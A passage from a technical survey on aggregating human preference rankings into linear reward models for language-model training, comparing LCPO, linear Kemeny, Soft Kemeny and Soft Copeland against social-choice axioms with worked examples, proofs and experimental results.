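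Leaving the unanimous pairs out of step 3 gives plain leximax Copeland, which violates PO because it is a C1 rule. In the nine-candidate example, f has the highest score but can't come first, and p1 and p2 follow with six wins each. If ties go to the lower number, plain leximax Copeland puts p1 first in every profile with those majorities, including the one in which all five voters prefer f to p1. In that profile, LCPO rejects p1 and puts p2 first. In the profile where everyone prefers f to p2, LCPO puts p1 first.

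### A Condorcet winner that cannot come first

Ge and colleagues' seven candidates around the origin make a good test case. Name them as in the nine-candidate example: p1, p2 and p3 lie one unit along the three axes, q1, q2 and q3 lie at the opposite points, and f is at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). There are three voters:

- Voter 1, with vector (10, 2, 1), ranks them p1, f, p2, p3, q3, q2, q1.
- Voter 2, with vector (2, 10, 1), ranks them p2, f, p1, p3, q3, q1, q2.
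- Voter 3, with vector (2, 1, 10), ranks them p3, f, p1, p2, q2, q1, q3.

The majority ranking is f, p1, p2, p3, q3, q2, q1, so the Copeland scores run from 6 for f down to 0 for q1. Every voter ranks f and all the p's above all the q's, which makes twelve pairs unanimous. The reward gap between p1 and q1 is 2θ₁, so θ₁ must be at least 1/2, and the same holds for θ₂ and θ₃.

LCPO tests f first. The test fails because f lies inside the solid whose corners are the other six, so no linear reward can put f at the top. LCPO then moves on to p1. In the table, S is the sum of the three weights, so the reward of f is S/4.

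| Place | Candidate tested | Copeland score | What the test adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | 6 | S/4 at least 1 above each weight | fails |
| 1 | p1 | 5 | θ₁ at least 1 above θ₂, θ₃ and S/4 | passes |
| 2 | f | 6 | S/4 at least 1 above θ₂ and θ₃ | passes |
| 3 | p2 | 4 | θ₂ at least 1 above θ₃ | passes |
| 4 | p3 | 3 | nothing new | passes |
| 5 | q3 | 2 | nothing new | passes |
| 6 | q2 | 1 | nothing new | passes |
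| 7 | q1 | 0 | nothing new | passes |

The vector (10, 2, 1) satisfies every successful test, so LCPO ends with voter 1's ranking. This ranking differs from the majority preference on only one of the 21 pairs, f and p1. No linear reward could do better, because every linear reward ranks some candidate above f, and f beats every other candidate by majority.

### Why the four guarantees hold

Ge and colleagues proved that LCPO satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and winner monotonicity. They assume throughout that every voter's ranking is feasible, but some of the four proofs rely on this assumption more than others.

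LCPO satisfies PO because every test includes all the unanimous pairs. The assumption is needed only to ensure that LCPO returns a ranking, and a single voter with a feasible ranking is enough for that.

The proof of PMC doesn't use the assumption. Suppose the majority ranking exists and is feasible. The Copeland scores then follow the majority ranking, so LCPO tests the candidates in that order. A θ that produces the majority ranking also satisfies the unanimous pairs, so each candidate passes its first test.

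For majority consistency, suppose that more than half the voters place x first. Then x beats every other candidate, so LCPO tests it first. It passes because one of those voters has a feasible ranking, which puts x first and respects every unanimous preference. The assumption matters more here because the feasible ranking must come from a voter who puts x first.

Winner monotonicity takes a longer argument. Suppose that LCPO puts x first, and then one voter moves x up. This can't lower x's Copeland score or raise anyone else's, so any candidate that LCPO now tests before x was also tested before x earlier, and failed. The change doesn't affect pairs without x. No candidate was unanimously preferred to x before, since x came first, and none is now. The list of unanimous pairs can therefore change only by gaining pairs that x wins. These added pairs can only rule out rankings, so the candidates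 tested before x still fail. They don't rule out any ranking with x at the top, so x still passes. The argument uses the assumption only to guarantee that LCPO returned a ranking before the change, so the voter's new ranking doesn't have to be feasible.

### Voters who don't fit the linear model

If voters' rankings aren't feasible, there may be no linear reward that satisfies all the unanimous pairs. Suppose three candidates have feature values 0, 1 and 2, and every voter ranks the middle one first, which no linear reward can do. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that every candidate then fails the test for first place, so LCPO returns nothing. They add that nobody can check whether the rankings are feasible without collecting complete rankings, and they propose a single linear program that always returns a reward by allowing corrections to the linear part.

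A developer can, however, check a weaker condition by solving one linear program, with the unanimous pairs as its only constraints, to find out whether LCPO will return a ranking. If it will, PO, PMC and winner monotonicity hold by the arguments above, whatever the voters' full rankings are.

Majority consistency can still fail. Suppose three voters rank the candidates on the line in the orders 1, 0, 2; 1, 2, 0; and 2, 1, 0. The only unanimous preference is for 1 over 0, which requires a positive θ. LCPO therefore returns 2, 1, 0, although two of the three voters put candidate 1 first.

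Ge and colleagues also suggest fitting a linear reward to each voter's comparisons and running the rule on the resulting rankings. This makes every voter's ranking feasible. But LCPO then preserves the preferences that the fitted rankings share, and these may differ from what the voters chose.

### What it takes to run

In the worst case, every remaining candidate tested for a place fails except the last one. Filling all the places then takes m + (m − 1) + … + 1, or m(m + 1)/2, linear programs, which is about two million for 2,000 candidates. Each program has only k variables, one per feature, but Nasipuri and colleagues note that it must include all the unanimous pairs. With 2,000 candidates there are 1,999,000 pairs, and if three voters ranked the candidates independently at random, about a quarter of the pairs would be unanimous.

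Many of these constraints are redundant. If everyone prefers x to y and y to z, the constraints on those two pairs already put x above z. Testing the complete Copeland ranking first also makes sense, since LCPO returns that ranking whenever it is feasible. A vector found in one test can also make later tests unnecessary. In the seven-candidate example, if the solver finds (10, 2, 1) when it tests p1 for first place, it can skip the other six programs. These shortcuts don't remove the worst case, in which most tests fail.

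A more basic obstacle is that LCPO has no separate loss term for each comparison. Engineers usually train reward models by adding up such terms over small batches and following the gradient. In LCPO, a Copeland score depends on every pair that includes the candidate, and each test depends on all the places already filled. The output also jumps, because one vote can reverse a majority and change which candidate comes first. With no gradient to pass back into the language model that supplies the features, the features have to stay frozen. Hollender and Kraiczy call LCPO a combinatorial approach and look instead for guarantees that work with loss-based training.

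In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) implemented LCPO and compared it with Bradley–Terry training on the six-candidate example, with e = 0.01, d = 2 and 60% of voters in the majority. The experiment used between 5 and 2,000 noisy comparisons per pair and ran each setting with thirty random seeds. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, Bradley–Terry training violated both PO and PMC in every run. LCPO never violated PO, and with 100 or more comparisons per pair it always returned the majority ranking.

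This test is easier than it sounds. If the noise follows the usual Bradley–Terry formula at the scale that Rawat gives, about 38% of the labels on c' and c favour c, even though every voter prefers c'. With five noisy labels per pair, LCPO could hardly have ranked c' above c in every run unless it received the unanimous pair as an input. With d = 2, that input also requires the second weight to exceed half the first. Once a is in first place, the only feasible ranking left is a, a', b, b', c', c, so the labels were needed only to put a first.

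Both methods usually rank candidate a first, and a is the minority's least favourite. As Rawat points out, the worst-off group therefore gained nothing from the switch to LCPO.

Rawat also breaks ties in Copeland scores by the size of the vote margins, whereas Ge and colleagues allow any order. The four guarantees still hold. Moving a candidate up can only improve its vote margins and worsen its rivals' margins against it, so it never loses a tie-break it used to win.

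There is still no evidence from real annotations about LCPO. Nasipuri and colleagues tested their own programs and Bradley–Terry training on rankings by real people, but they didn't include LCPO.

### An order without reward gaps

LCPO determines the order of the rewards but not how far apart they are. In the seven-candidate example, the vectors (20, 2, 1) and (20, 5, 1) both pass every test. Under (20, 2, 1), the reward gap is 3.75 between f and p2 and 1 between p2 and p3. Under (20, 5, 1), these gaps are 1.5 and 4.

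The difference matters when developers use the rewards to train a language model. The usual training objective favours responses with high rewards and penalises departures from the original model. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the ideal solution to this objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how much weight it gets, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the seven candidates are responses to one prompt and β is 1. The votes and the ranking are the same under (20, 2, 1) and (20, 5, 1), but the first multiplies the odds of f against p2 by about 43 and the second by about 4.5. For p2 against p3, the factors are about 2.7 and 55 respectively.

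An engineer could always take the shortest θ that passes. Here that is (8, 1.5, 0.5), but its reward gaps bear little relation to the votes. The gap is 1 both between p2 and p3, on which the voters split two to one, and between p3 and q3, on which they all agree. The largest gap among the top four candidates is 5.5, between p1 and f, and there the majority prefers f. Bradley–Terry rewards do reflect vote shares to some extent.

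The choice of θ also affects responses outside the training set. Suppose a new response's features differ from another's by (−0.08, −0.08, 1). All three voters would prefer the new response, by reward gaps of 0.04, 0.04 and 9.76. The vector (10, 2, 1) also ranks it higher, but the shortest vector gives it a reward 0.26 lower than the other's. Both vectors produce LCPO's ranking of the original seven. LCPO guarantees PO only for the candidates that the voters ranked, and Hollender and Kraiczy argue that such guarantees should extend to unseen comparisons.

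### Pooling two groups of annotators

LCPO violates separability. Ge and colleagues show this with seven candidates, a to g, and eight voters in two groups.

| Group | Rankings, best to worst |
|---|---|
| One (five voters) | agdefbc; bacedgf; baedfgc; cefgbad; dcfgbea |
| Two (three voters) | adbfcge; baedcgf; caebfgd |

Place the seven candidates one unit along seven different axes. Every ranking is then feasible, and LCPO simply ranks by Copeland score.

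| Voters | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Group two | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All eight | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If we break ties alphabetically, each group alone yields the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f, g, but the groups together yield b, a, c, d, e, f, g.

Copeland scores don't reflect how close each contest was. In group one, b beats a by four votes to one but loses to f and g by three votes to two, which leaves b one win short of a. Everyone in group two prefers b to f and g, so combining the groups turns both defeats into wins. Group two prefers a to b by only two votes to one, so b still beats a in the combined vote.

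The combined ranking isn't obviously wrong, though. Among all eight voters, b beats every other candidate by five votes to three, so any Condorcet-consistent rule must put b first.

### Leximax with other scores

The two parts of LCPO can also be used separately. "Leximax" turns any ordering of the candidates into a feasible ranking by filling each place, from the top down, with the highest candidate in the ordering that can take it. "Subject to PO" adds the unanimous pairs to the test of whether a candidate can take a place. If the ordering is already feasible, leximax returns it unchanged. PMC applies only when the majority ranking is feasible, so any classical rule that satisfies PMC still satisfies it after the conversion. The conversion doesn't always preserve PO. Ranking by Copeland score satisfies PO, but plain leximax Copeland doesn't.

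Ge and colleagues also apply leximax to plurality, which scores each candidate by the number of voters who put it first. The resulting rule, leximax plurality, satisfies majority consistency, winner monotonicity and separability.

The candidate with the highest plurality score always comes first, because at least one voter has a feasible ranking with that candidate at the top. This again uses the assumption about voters' rankings. Majority consistency follows, and so does winner monotonicity, since moving the winner up can't reduce its number of first places or increase any other candidate's.

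Separability holds because plurality scores add up when groups combine. Suppose two groups yield the same ranking, with y in third place. If another candidate z has a higher score than y in the combined data, z must have a higher score than y in at least one of the groups. In that group, leximax plurality tested z before y for any place that both could still take. If z ranks below y, it failed the test for third place. That test depends only on the features and the two places already filled, so z fails it again when the groups combine, and y takes third place. The same reasoning works for every place, and for equal scores if ties always break the same way.

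This proof doesn't work for LCPO, because the Copeland scores from two groups of voters don't sum to the scores in the combined data. Adding "subject to PO" to leximax plurality would also undermine the proof, since the tests would then depend on the votes. A preference that is unanimous in one group may not be unanimous in the combined data, so a candidate that failed a test in that group could pass it in the combined data.

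Leximax plurality uses only each voter's first choice, so it violates both PMC and PO. Suppose two voters rank three candidates x, y, z; two rank them z, y, x; and one ranks them y, x, z. If every ranking is feasible, PMC requires the majority ranking y, x, z. But y has the fewest first places, so leximax plurality puts it last. If instead all five voters rank the candidates x, y, z, then y and z both have a score of zero, and a tie-break in favour of z reverses the unanimous preference for y over z.

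## Minimising overruled comparisons, exactly and with smooth losses

LCPO treats a 51–49 majority and a 99–1 majority alike and makes an exception only for unanimity. Kemeny's rule, which John Kemeny introduced in 1959, counts every vote. A ranking overrules a vote for x over y if it puts y above x, and Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that overrules the fewest votes. Ge and colleagues define linear Kemeny as the same rule restricted to feasible rankings. It minimises

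L_K(θ) = sum over ordered pairs (x, y) of n(x over y) · 1[r(y) > r(x)],

where the last factor is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The formula needs one safeguard. The vector θ = 0 ties all the candidates and so overrules nobody, which means that the search has to exclude vectors that leave ties.

### What counting votes secures

Linear Kemeny fits the general loss from the first section, with ℓ as the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. The convex-loss theorem doesn't apply because this step function isn't convex. A convex function that is 0 at z = −1 and 1 at z = 1 can be at most 3/4 at z = 1/2, but the step function is 1 there.

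The six-candidate example shows why this helps. The majority's ranking overrules a third of the voters on 14 of the 15 pairs and no voters on the remaining pair, c' and c. Reversing that pair would add one overruled comparison for every voter, however similar the two candidates' features are. Correcting the same mistake barely reduces the Bradley–Terry loss.

An equivalent way of counting makes the axioms easier to check. On each pair, any ranking overrules at least as many votes as the smaller side has, so we can subtract that number from every ranking's total without changing their order. As Peters (2026) explains in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, the remainder is the sum of the vote margins of the majorities that the ranking overrules. For the seven candidates around the origin, LCPO's ranking overrules a single majority with a vote margin of 1. Every other feasible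 ranking has a larger sum, so linear Kemeny returns LCPO's ranking too.

PMC follows at once. If the majority ranking is feasible, it overrules no majority, and any other ranking overrules at least one.

Separability holds because the number of comparisons a ranking overrules in two groups of voters combined is the sum of its numbers for each group. If the same ranking overrules the fewest comparisons in each group, it is also chosen for the two together, provided that ties always break the same way. Winner monotonicity holds too. Suppose x comes first and a voter moves x up past three candidates. Every ranking with x at the top then overrules three fewer comparisons, and no other ranking's total can fall by more than three, so x still comes first.

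Linear Kemeny uses the sizes of majorities, so it isn't a C1 rule, and the theorem that every C1 rule violates PO doesn't apply to it. In the nine-candidate profile where all five voters prefer f to p1, putting p1 first overrules majorities with a total vote margin of at least 7, compared with only 5 for putting p4 first.

### How it can overrule everyone

Linear Kemeny still violates Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove this using an example with twenty candidates, seven features and six voters. The candidates form seven groups, and all six voters rank the groups in the same order. Within each group, the order depends on a single comparison between two weights.

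| Group | Condition for the listed order | Voters for | Voters against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | θ₁ > θ₂ | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5 | θ₂ > θ₃ | 5 | 1 |
| 6, 7, 8 | θ₃ > θ₄ | 5 | 1 |
| 9, 10, 11 | θ₄ > θ₅ | 5 | 1 |
| 12, 13, 14 | θ₅ > θ₆ | 5 | 1 |
| 15, 16, 17 | θ₆ > θ₇ | 5 | 1 |
| 18, 19, 20 | θ₇ > θ₁ | 5 | 1 |

The seven conditions form a cycle, so no θ satisfies them all. Each voter breaks a different one of the last six. The rule must break one too, and which one depends on the vote margins overruled. Reversing 1 and 2 overrules six votes to none on a single pair, a margin of 6. In a group of three, the middle candidate's features lie halfway between those of the other two, so all three pairs reverse together, each with a margin of 4, for a total of 12. Counting individual votes, the first option overrules 24 comparisons in total and the second 30.

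Linear Kemeny therefore ranks candidate 2 above candidate 1, although all six voters prefer 1 to 2. All six voters also rank candidate 1 first, so linear Kemeny violates majority consistency and Condorcet consistency too.

This could not happen with free rewards. Suppose everyone prefers x to y but a ranking puts y above x. If we swap them, no vote on that pair is overruled. The swap can't increase the number of overruled votes in comparisons with the candidates ranked between them, because x does at least as well against each of those candidates as y does. The swapped ranking therefore overrules fewer votes in total, so Kemeny's rule would never have chosen the original. The argument fails with linear rewards because the swapped ranking may not be feasible, as in the example, where swapping 1 and 2 would complete the circle.

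The obvious repair is to require the ranking to respect every unanimous preference, as LCPO does. Ge and colleagues show that the rule then loses separability. With the same six voters, candidate 1 must now stay above 2, so a group of three candidates has to reverse, and the six ways of doing this tie. Suppose the tie-break reverses 3, 4 and 5. Now take a second set of three voters, two of whom reverse 3, 4 and 5, while the third reverses only 1 and 2.

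| Group that the ranking reverses | Votes overruled, first six voters | Second three voters | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 24 (breaks PO) | 8 | 32 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 30 | 4 | 34 |

Each set of voters alone yields the ranking that reverses 3, 4 and 5. When the sets are combined, the third new voter disagrees with the others about 1 and 2, so the constraint on that pair disappears, and reversing 1 and 2 gives a lower loss than reversing 3, 4 and 5. Eight of the nine voters place candidate 1 first, so the repaired rule still violates majority consistency. It still satisfies PMC, because a feasible majority ranking already respects every unanimous preference.

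### How hard the exact problem is

Computing Kemeny's rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Researchers proved this in 1989 for elections in general and in 2001 for every even number of voters from four up. The three-voter case stayed open until July 2026, when Peters proved that it is also hard. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof, Peters simplified it with further help from AI, and a version in Lean confirms it. The result extends to every larger odd number of voters, because adding two voters with opposite rankings changes no vote margin. The problem is easy only with one or two voters, since any voter's ranking is then optimal.

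The related Slater rule picks a ranking that overrules the fewest majorities, whatever their size, which amounts to minimising the 0-1 loss on majority labels. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) shows that even recognising an optimal Slater ranking is intractable in general.

Linear rewards make exact minimisation easier only when there are few features. Ge and colleagues mention a brute-force search through all the feasible rankings. With two features, θ crosses each pair's dividing line twice as it turns through a full circle, so 2,000 candidates allow at most 3,998,000 rankings, which a computer can check. With three features, the limit is about four trillion. With enough features to make every ranking feasible, linear Kemeny is the same as Kemeny's rule.

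### Why a convex loss cannot stand in

Gradient descent can't minimise the 0-1 loss directly, because a step function is flat on both sides of the step. Machine learning researchers usually replace it with a convex loss that is easier to minimise and has the same best answer. This works for yes-or-no classification but not for rankings, as search engine researchers discovered well before anyone applied voting theory to reward models.

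Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014) show in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* that a system that learns one score for each of r documents by minimising a convex loss, then sorts by score, cannot always find the ranking that overrules the fewest comparisons, even with unlimited data and unrestricted scores. They prove that a convex loss would need a number of learned functions proportional to r². One function per pair would be enough, but *Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses* (2018) points out that turning the pairwise values into a ranking is itself the NP-hard problem of minimising overruled comparisons.

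*The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012) shows that common convex losses fail even in low-noise settings, where the best ranking is easy to find. The five voters from the majority-label section are a small example. Three rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. Kemeny's rule returns a, b, c, which overrules four of their pairwise comparisons, while the Bradley–Terry loss puts b first, which overrules at least five.

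The majority-label loss is convex and satisfies PMC, which is possible because it isn't a sum over individual votes. It needs the majority result for each pair before training starts. An engineer who wants to feed in votes one at a time and still satisfy PMC has to use a nonconvex loss.

### Soft Kemeny

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, do exactly that. Their Soft Kemeny loss replaces the step with a smooth curve. For a vote for x over y, with D = r(x) − r(y), the loss is

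σ(−D/T),

where T is a positive number called the temperature. The loss is near 0 when the reward gap clearly agrees with the vote, near 1 when it clearly disagrees, and 1/2 at a tie. As T shrinks, the curve steepens into the 0-1 loss.

Suppose a share p of the voters prefer x. Because σ(z) and σ(−z) add up to 1, the average loss on the pair is

(1 − p) + (2p − 1) · σ(−D/T).

The first part is constant, and 2p − 1 is the vote margin divided by the number of voters. Opposing votes therefore cancel, and the remainder pushes the reward gap only in the majority's direction. With a two-to-one split, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.69. Here the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as it does when voters are unanimous, but a third as fast.

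PMC follows from the same lower-bound argument as for majority labels, except that a wrong pair now adds at least half its vote margin to the loss. The argument again requires that the size of θ be unrestricted.

The price of the smooth step shows up in the gradient. The derivative of the loss with respect to D is

−(1/T) · σ(D/T) · (1 − σ(D/T)).

The gradient is always negative, so gradient descent always moves a pair towards agreement with the vote. An and colleagues point out that the gradient shrinks for pairs already in the right order by a wide reward gap, which is desirable in a rule that counts disagreements. But the formula is symmetric in the reward gap D, so the gradient shrinks just as fast for pairs in the wrong order by a wide gap.

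| Reward gap D | Size of the slope, Soft Kemeny (T = 1) | Size of the slope, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

At T = 1, the Soft Kemeny slope is the Bradley–Terry slope multiplied by the probability the model assigns to the vote, so votes with low probability hardly change the model.

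The loss is also not convex. It is 0.88 at D = −2 and 0.50 at D = 0, which average 0.69, but it is 0.73 at the midpoint, D = −1.

Suppose two responses, x and y, have rewards that can be adjusted independently. Every voter prefers x, but the model starts with x's reward ten points below y's. With a step size of 0.1, the Bradley–Terry loss closes the gap in about 55 steps. Soft Kemeny needs about 110,000 steps at T = 1, and about 600 million at T = 1/2, where it approximates the Kemeny rule more closely. Starting both rewards at zero avoids this particular problem, but an engineer who retrains an existing reward model may not have that choice.

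The Soft Kemeny loss can do well from a good starting point. In the six-candidate example with d = 1/2 and e = 0.01, gradient descent from zero on this loss, averaged over voters, reaches the majority ranking in about 100,000 steps, compared with roughly 700,000 with majority labels. The difference comes from the three pairs of near-copies. Majority labels count each pair once, but Soft Kemeny counts the unanimous pair three times as much as each of the other two, so that pair outweighs the other two combined.

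### What lowering the temperature does

An and colleagues prove that, for any fixed rewards without ties, the average loss approaches the share of comparisons that the rewards overrule as the temperature T goes to 0. They also prove that if the best parameters at lower and lower temperatures converge to a vector that leaves no ties, that vector produces a Kemeny ranking, or the best feasible ranking if no Kemeny ranking is feasible.

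The condition about ties matters a great deal for linear rewards, because the loss depends only on the ratio of θ to T. Halving the temperature therefore halves the best θ, and the ranking is the same at every temperature. As the temperature falls, the best θ shrinks towards 0, where everything ties and the theorem no longer applies.

A small example shows that this ranking can be the wrong one. Three candidates have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 3. Six voters rank them 1, 3, 0 and five rank them 1, 0, 3. (None of these rankings is feasible, but the theorem doesn't require that.) A positive θ gives the ranking 3, 1, 0, which overrules 16 votes. A negative θ gives 0, 1, 3, which overrules 17. Linear Kemeny therefore chooses 3, 1, 0. The Soft Kemeny loss at T = 1 is

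11σ(−θ) + 11σ(2θ) + 6σ(−3θ) + 5σ(3θ).

The loss approaches 16 as θ grows, but its minimum is 15.3, at θ ≈ −1, which gives the other ranking. There the model correctly predicts that 1 beats 3, with fairly high probability, and wrongly predicts that 0 beats 1, with lower probability. Keeping these probabilities away from 0 and 1 gives a lower loss than any definite ranking could.

With free rewards, hedging can't bring the total loss below the number of votes that the best ranking overrules. The value σ(−D/T) is also the chance that y would rank above x if we added independent Gumbel noise with scale T to every reward before sorting. The total loss is therefore the average number of votes that the resulting random ranking overrules, and this average can't be lower than the number for the best ranking. With linear rewards, no θ can produce some of these random rankings, so the average can be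 lower than the number for any feasible ranking.

In the same example, gradient descent converges to θ = −1 when it starts from zero, but if it starts from a θ above about 1, θ grows towards infinity and the final ranking is linear Kemeny's.

Lowering the temperature T can change which ranking has the lower loss only if the length of θ is limited. For example, if θ can only be 1 or −1, linear Kemeny's ranking has the lower loss once T falls below about 1/3. But limiting the weights also undermines PMC at any given temperature. The engineer then needs a temperature low enough for the closest pair of candidates, and gradients at that temperature vanish almost everywhere.

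### Soft Copeland and its name

An and colleagues propose a second loss, Soft Copeland, which they present as a smooth version of Copeland's rule. For a vote for x over y it is

−s(D) + (λ/2)D², with s(D) = tanh(β(σ(D/T) − 1/2)).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The number β controls how quickly s levels off (saturates) as the reward gap grows, and λ sets a penalty that keeps the gaps finite.

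Copeland's rule ignores the size of a majority, so a smooth version should as well. But a vote for y over x contributes +s(D), and averaging over the voters gives

−(2p − 1) · s(D) + (λ/2)D².

Each pair's weight is again its vote margin. With strong saturation, s(D) is close to 1 whenever x is ahead and close to −1 whenever it is behind. As λ also goes to 0, minimising the loss amounts to maximising the total vote margin of the majorities respected, which is Kemeny's objective. With very weak saturation and no penalty, the loss is a rescaled version of Soft Kemeny.

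The two rules differ in an example with five candidates. Candidate y beats x by nine votes, and every other margin is one vote. All the margins are odd, so by a theorem that Peters recounts, some set of voters produces them.

| Candidate | Beats | Copeland score | Sum of its vote margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | u, v, w | 3 | −6 |
| y | x (by nine), u | 2 | 8 |
| v | y, w | 2 | 0 |
| w | y, u | 2 | 0 |
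| u | v | 1 | −2 |

Copeland's rule ranks x first. Under Kemeny's rule, any ranking with x first overrules the nine-vote majority for y, and at least one more because u, v and w form a cycle, for a total of at least 10. The ranking y, x, v, w, u has a total of only 3. A few other rankings also total 3, all with y above x. With free rewards, strong saturation and a small enough λ, Soft Copeland therefore doesn't rank x first.

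A large λ doesn't make the name accurate. It keeps all the reward gaps small, where s is nearly linear, so the optimal rewards are proportional to the last column of the table. Ranking by that column gives Borda's order, which puts x last.

Two theorems in the paper link the loss to Copeland's rule, but neither proves that minimising the loss gives Copeland's order. The first shows that the best reward gap for one pair in isolation has the majority's sign, which is also true of the Bradley–Terry loss. The second concerns a "soft Copeland score", the average of s over a candidate's rivals, which becomes wins minus losses in the limit. Those wins and losses come from the learned rewards, however, so the score only describes a candidate's place in the learned ranking, as it would for any reward model. With free rewards, the penalised majority-label loss does give Copeland's order.

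### Evidence from synthetic votes and elections

An and colleagues tested their losses on synthetic votes over 5, 7 or 9 alternatives. The votes came from populations with a clear order, a very sharp order, near-ties or majority cycles. Each alternative's reward was a free parameter. Bradley–Terry training missed the Copeland winner when there were cycles or near-ties, and Soft Kemeny came much closer than Bradley–Terry to the Kemeny ranking. In a second experiment, each vote came from one of several hidden groups with different tastes. Soft Kemeny ranked the Condorcet winner first whenever one existed, while Bradley–Terry training often failed to.

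Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner where the majorities were stable. This is weak evidence that it follows Copeland's rule in particular, since Kemeny's rule also puts a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. The experiments let every reward vary freely, so they could not reveal the violations of Pareto optimality that linear rewards cause.

The paper's table of axioms needs correcting because it lists linear Kemeny as satisfying PO but not majority consistency. Kemeny's rule satisfies both with free rewards, but the twenty-candidate example shows that it violates both with linear rewards. The table also uses the label PMC for Condorcet consistency and lists linear Kemeny as satisfying that too, although any Condorcet-consistent rule must also be majority consistent. In a separate review, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) warn that soft constraints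 may fail silently, and they list the certification of learned voting rules as an open problem.

Before the Soft Kemeny loss had that name, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024) used the same formula to rank game players and AI systems in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*. They prove that if there is a Condorcet winner and all ratings must stay within a fixed range, the ratings that minimise the loss give the winner the highest rating allowed. The winner has a positive vote margin in every term that involves it, so raising its rating always lowers the loss.

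The proof requires that one candidate's rating can be raised without changing the others. Linear rewards don't allow this. In the twenty-candidate example, raising the reward of candidate 1 means raising θ₁, which also raises the rewards of candidates 19 and 20. Even when ratings can be set independently, the winner may have to tie for the highest rating. For the five voters who rank a, b, c and b, c, a, candidates a and b tie at the maximum if T = 1 and the rating range is narrower than about 2.9. Lanctot and colleagues used a range of 100.

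They also have the best evidence on whether the lack of convexity hurts in practice. They ran gradient descent on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive of elections, sports results and similar data. On the 865 sets with at most ten alternatives, they compared the result with the exact Kemeny ranking. In the worst size group, the two disagreed on 4.3% of pairs on average. When a Condorcet winner existed, gradient descent put it first in at least 92% of cases in every size group up to 500 alternatives, but in only 56% of cases above 500. An exact solver for the smooth loss was no better, and with five alternatives it found the winner only 66% of the time because of numerical failures.

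Lanctot and colleagues also tried a convex loss. On a profile where two voters rank A, B, C and three rank C, A, B, it puts A first, although C is the Condorcet winner. But on 31,049 seven-player games of Diplomacy, it predicted unseen results slightly better than the alternatives. Its ranking got an average of 8.05 of the 21 pairs in each game wrong, compared with 8.10 for the smooth Kemeny loss and 8.34 for Elo, the chess rating system based on the Bradley–Terry model. There may therefore be little reason to give up convexity when the aim is prediction.

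### Tests with language models

Lanctot and colleagues left language models to future work. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, have since trained one with the same loss, but their aim was to protect against wrong labels. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, every expected vote margin shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε. Under this loss, the differences in expected loss between reward models shrink by the same factor, so the same model remains the best.

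They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B on 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results against reference responses.

| Dataset and share of flipped labels | Win rate, logistic loss | Win rate, Soft Kemeny loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH, none | 84.5% | 85.8% |
| Anthropic HH, 40% | 79.6% | 82.1% |
| UltraFeedback, none | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

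So the vanishing gradients did not stop a real language model from learning. But these runs used direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons and treats the change in a response's log-probability as its reward. Nishimori and colleagues trained an explicit reward model only on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit should win. With 40% of the labels flipped, it ordered 68.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 58.3% for a model trained with the logistic loss. Random flips also don't represent real disagreement between people well, and the experiments did not measure PO or PMC.

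Nishimori and colleagues also note that losses of this kind can recover the order of the rewards but not their sizes, because of the ever-growing reward gaps described above. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whether the vote was split two to one or unanimous, so the final gap depends on when training stops and on any penalty.

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also applies Kemeny's rule to language models, but without changing the reward model's own training. It starts from a reward model that compares two responses in writing. During reinforcement learning, this model compares pairs from a small group of sampled responses several times each, and the repeated judgments serve as votes. When the results form a cycle, a greedy procedure settles the pair with the largest vote margin first, then the next largest, and skips any result that would close a cycle. This is essentially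 the ranked pairs method from the first section, used as an approximation to Kemeny's rule that takes little computation. A response's reward is then proportional to the number of others it beats.

The trained model scored 35.8% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark with the reward model's stated probabilities as rewards, and 41.3% with the full method. This gain comes from the whole change from probabilities to rankings, and repairing cycles is only one part of that change. The voters here are repeated samples from one model, so the procedure smooths out that model's inconsistencies and does not resolve disagreements between people.

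## Adding a correction for each response to a linear reward

With linear rewards, LCPO and linear Kemeny can only choose among the feasible rankings. Nasipuri and colleagues relax the reward instead. They give each candidate x its own correction s(x), called slack, and add it to the linear part:

r(x) = ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩ + s(x).

For the three candidates on a line with features 0, 1 and 2, no linear reward ranks the middle one first. But θ = 1 with a slack of 1.001 for the middle candidate gives rewards of 0, 2.001 and 2. Slack can produce any ranking, even with θ = 0, so the method minimizes the total slack needed to satisfy the axioms.

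### The linear program

The program takes a list of required pairs and a number η, the smallest reward gap it accepts on each of them. It minimises the sum of t(x) over all candidates, subject to three sets of constraints:

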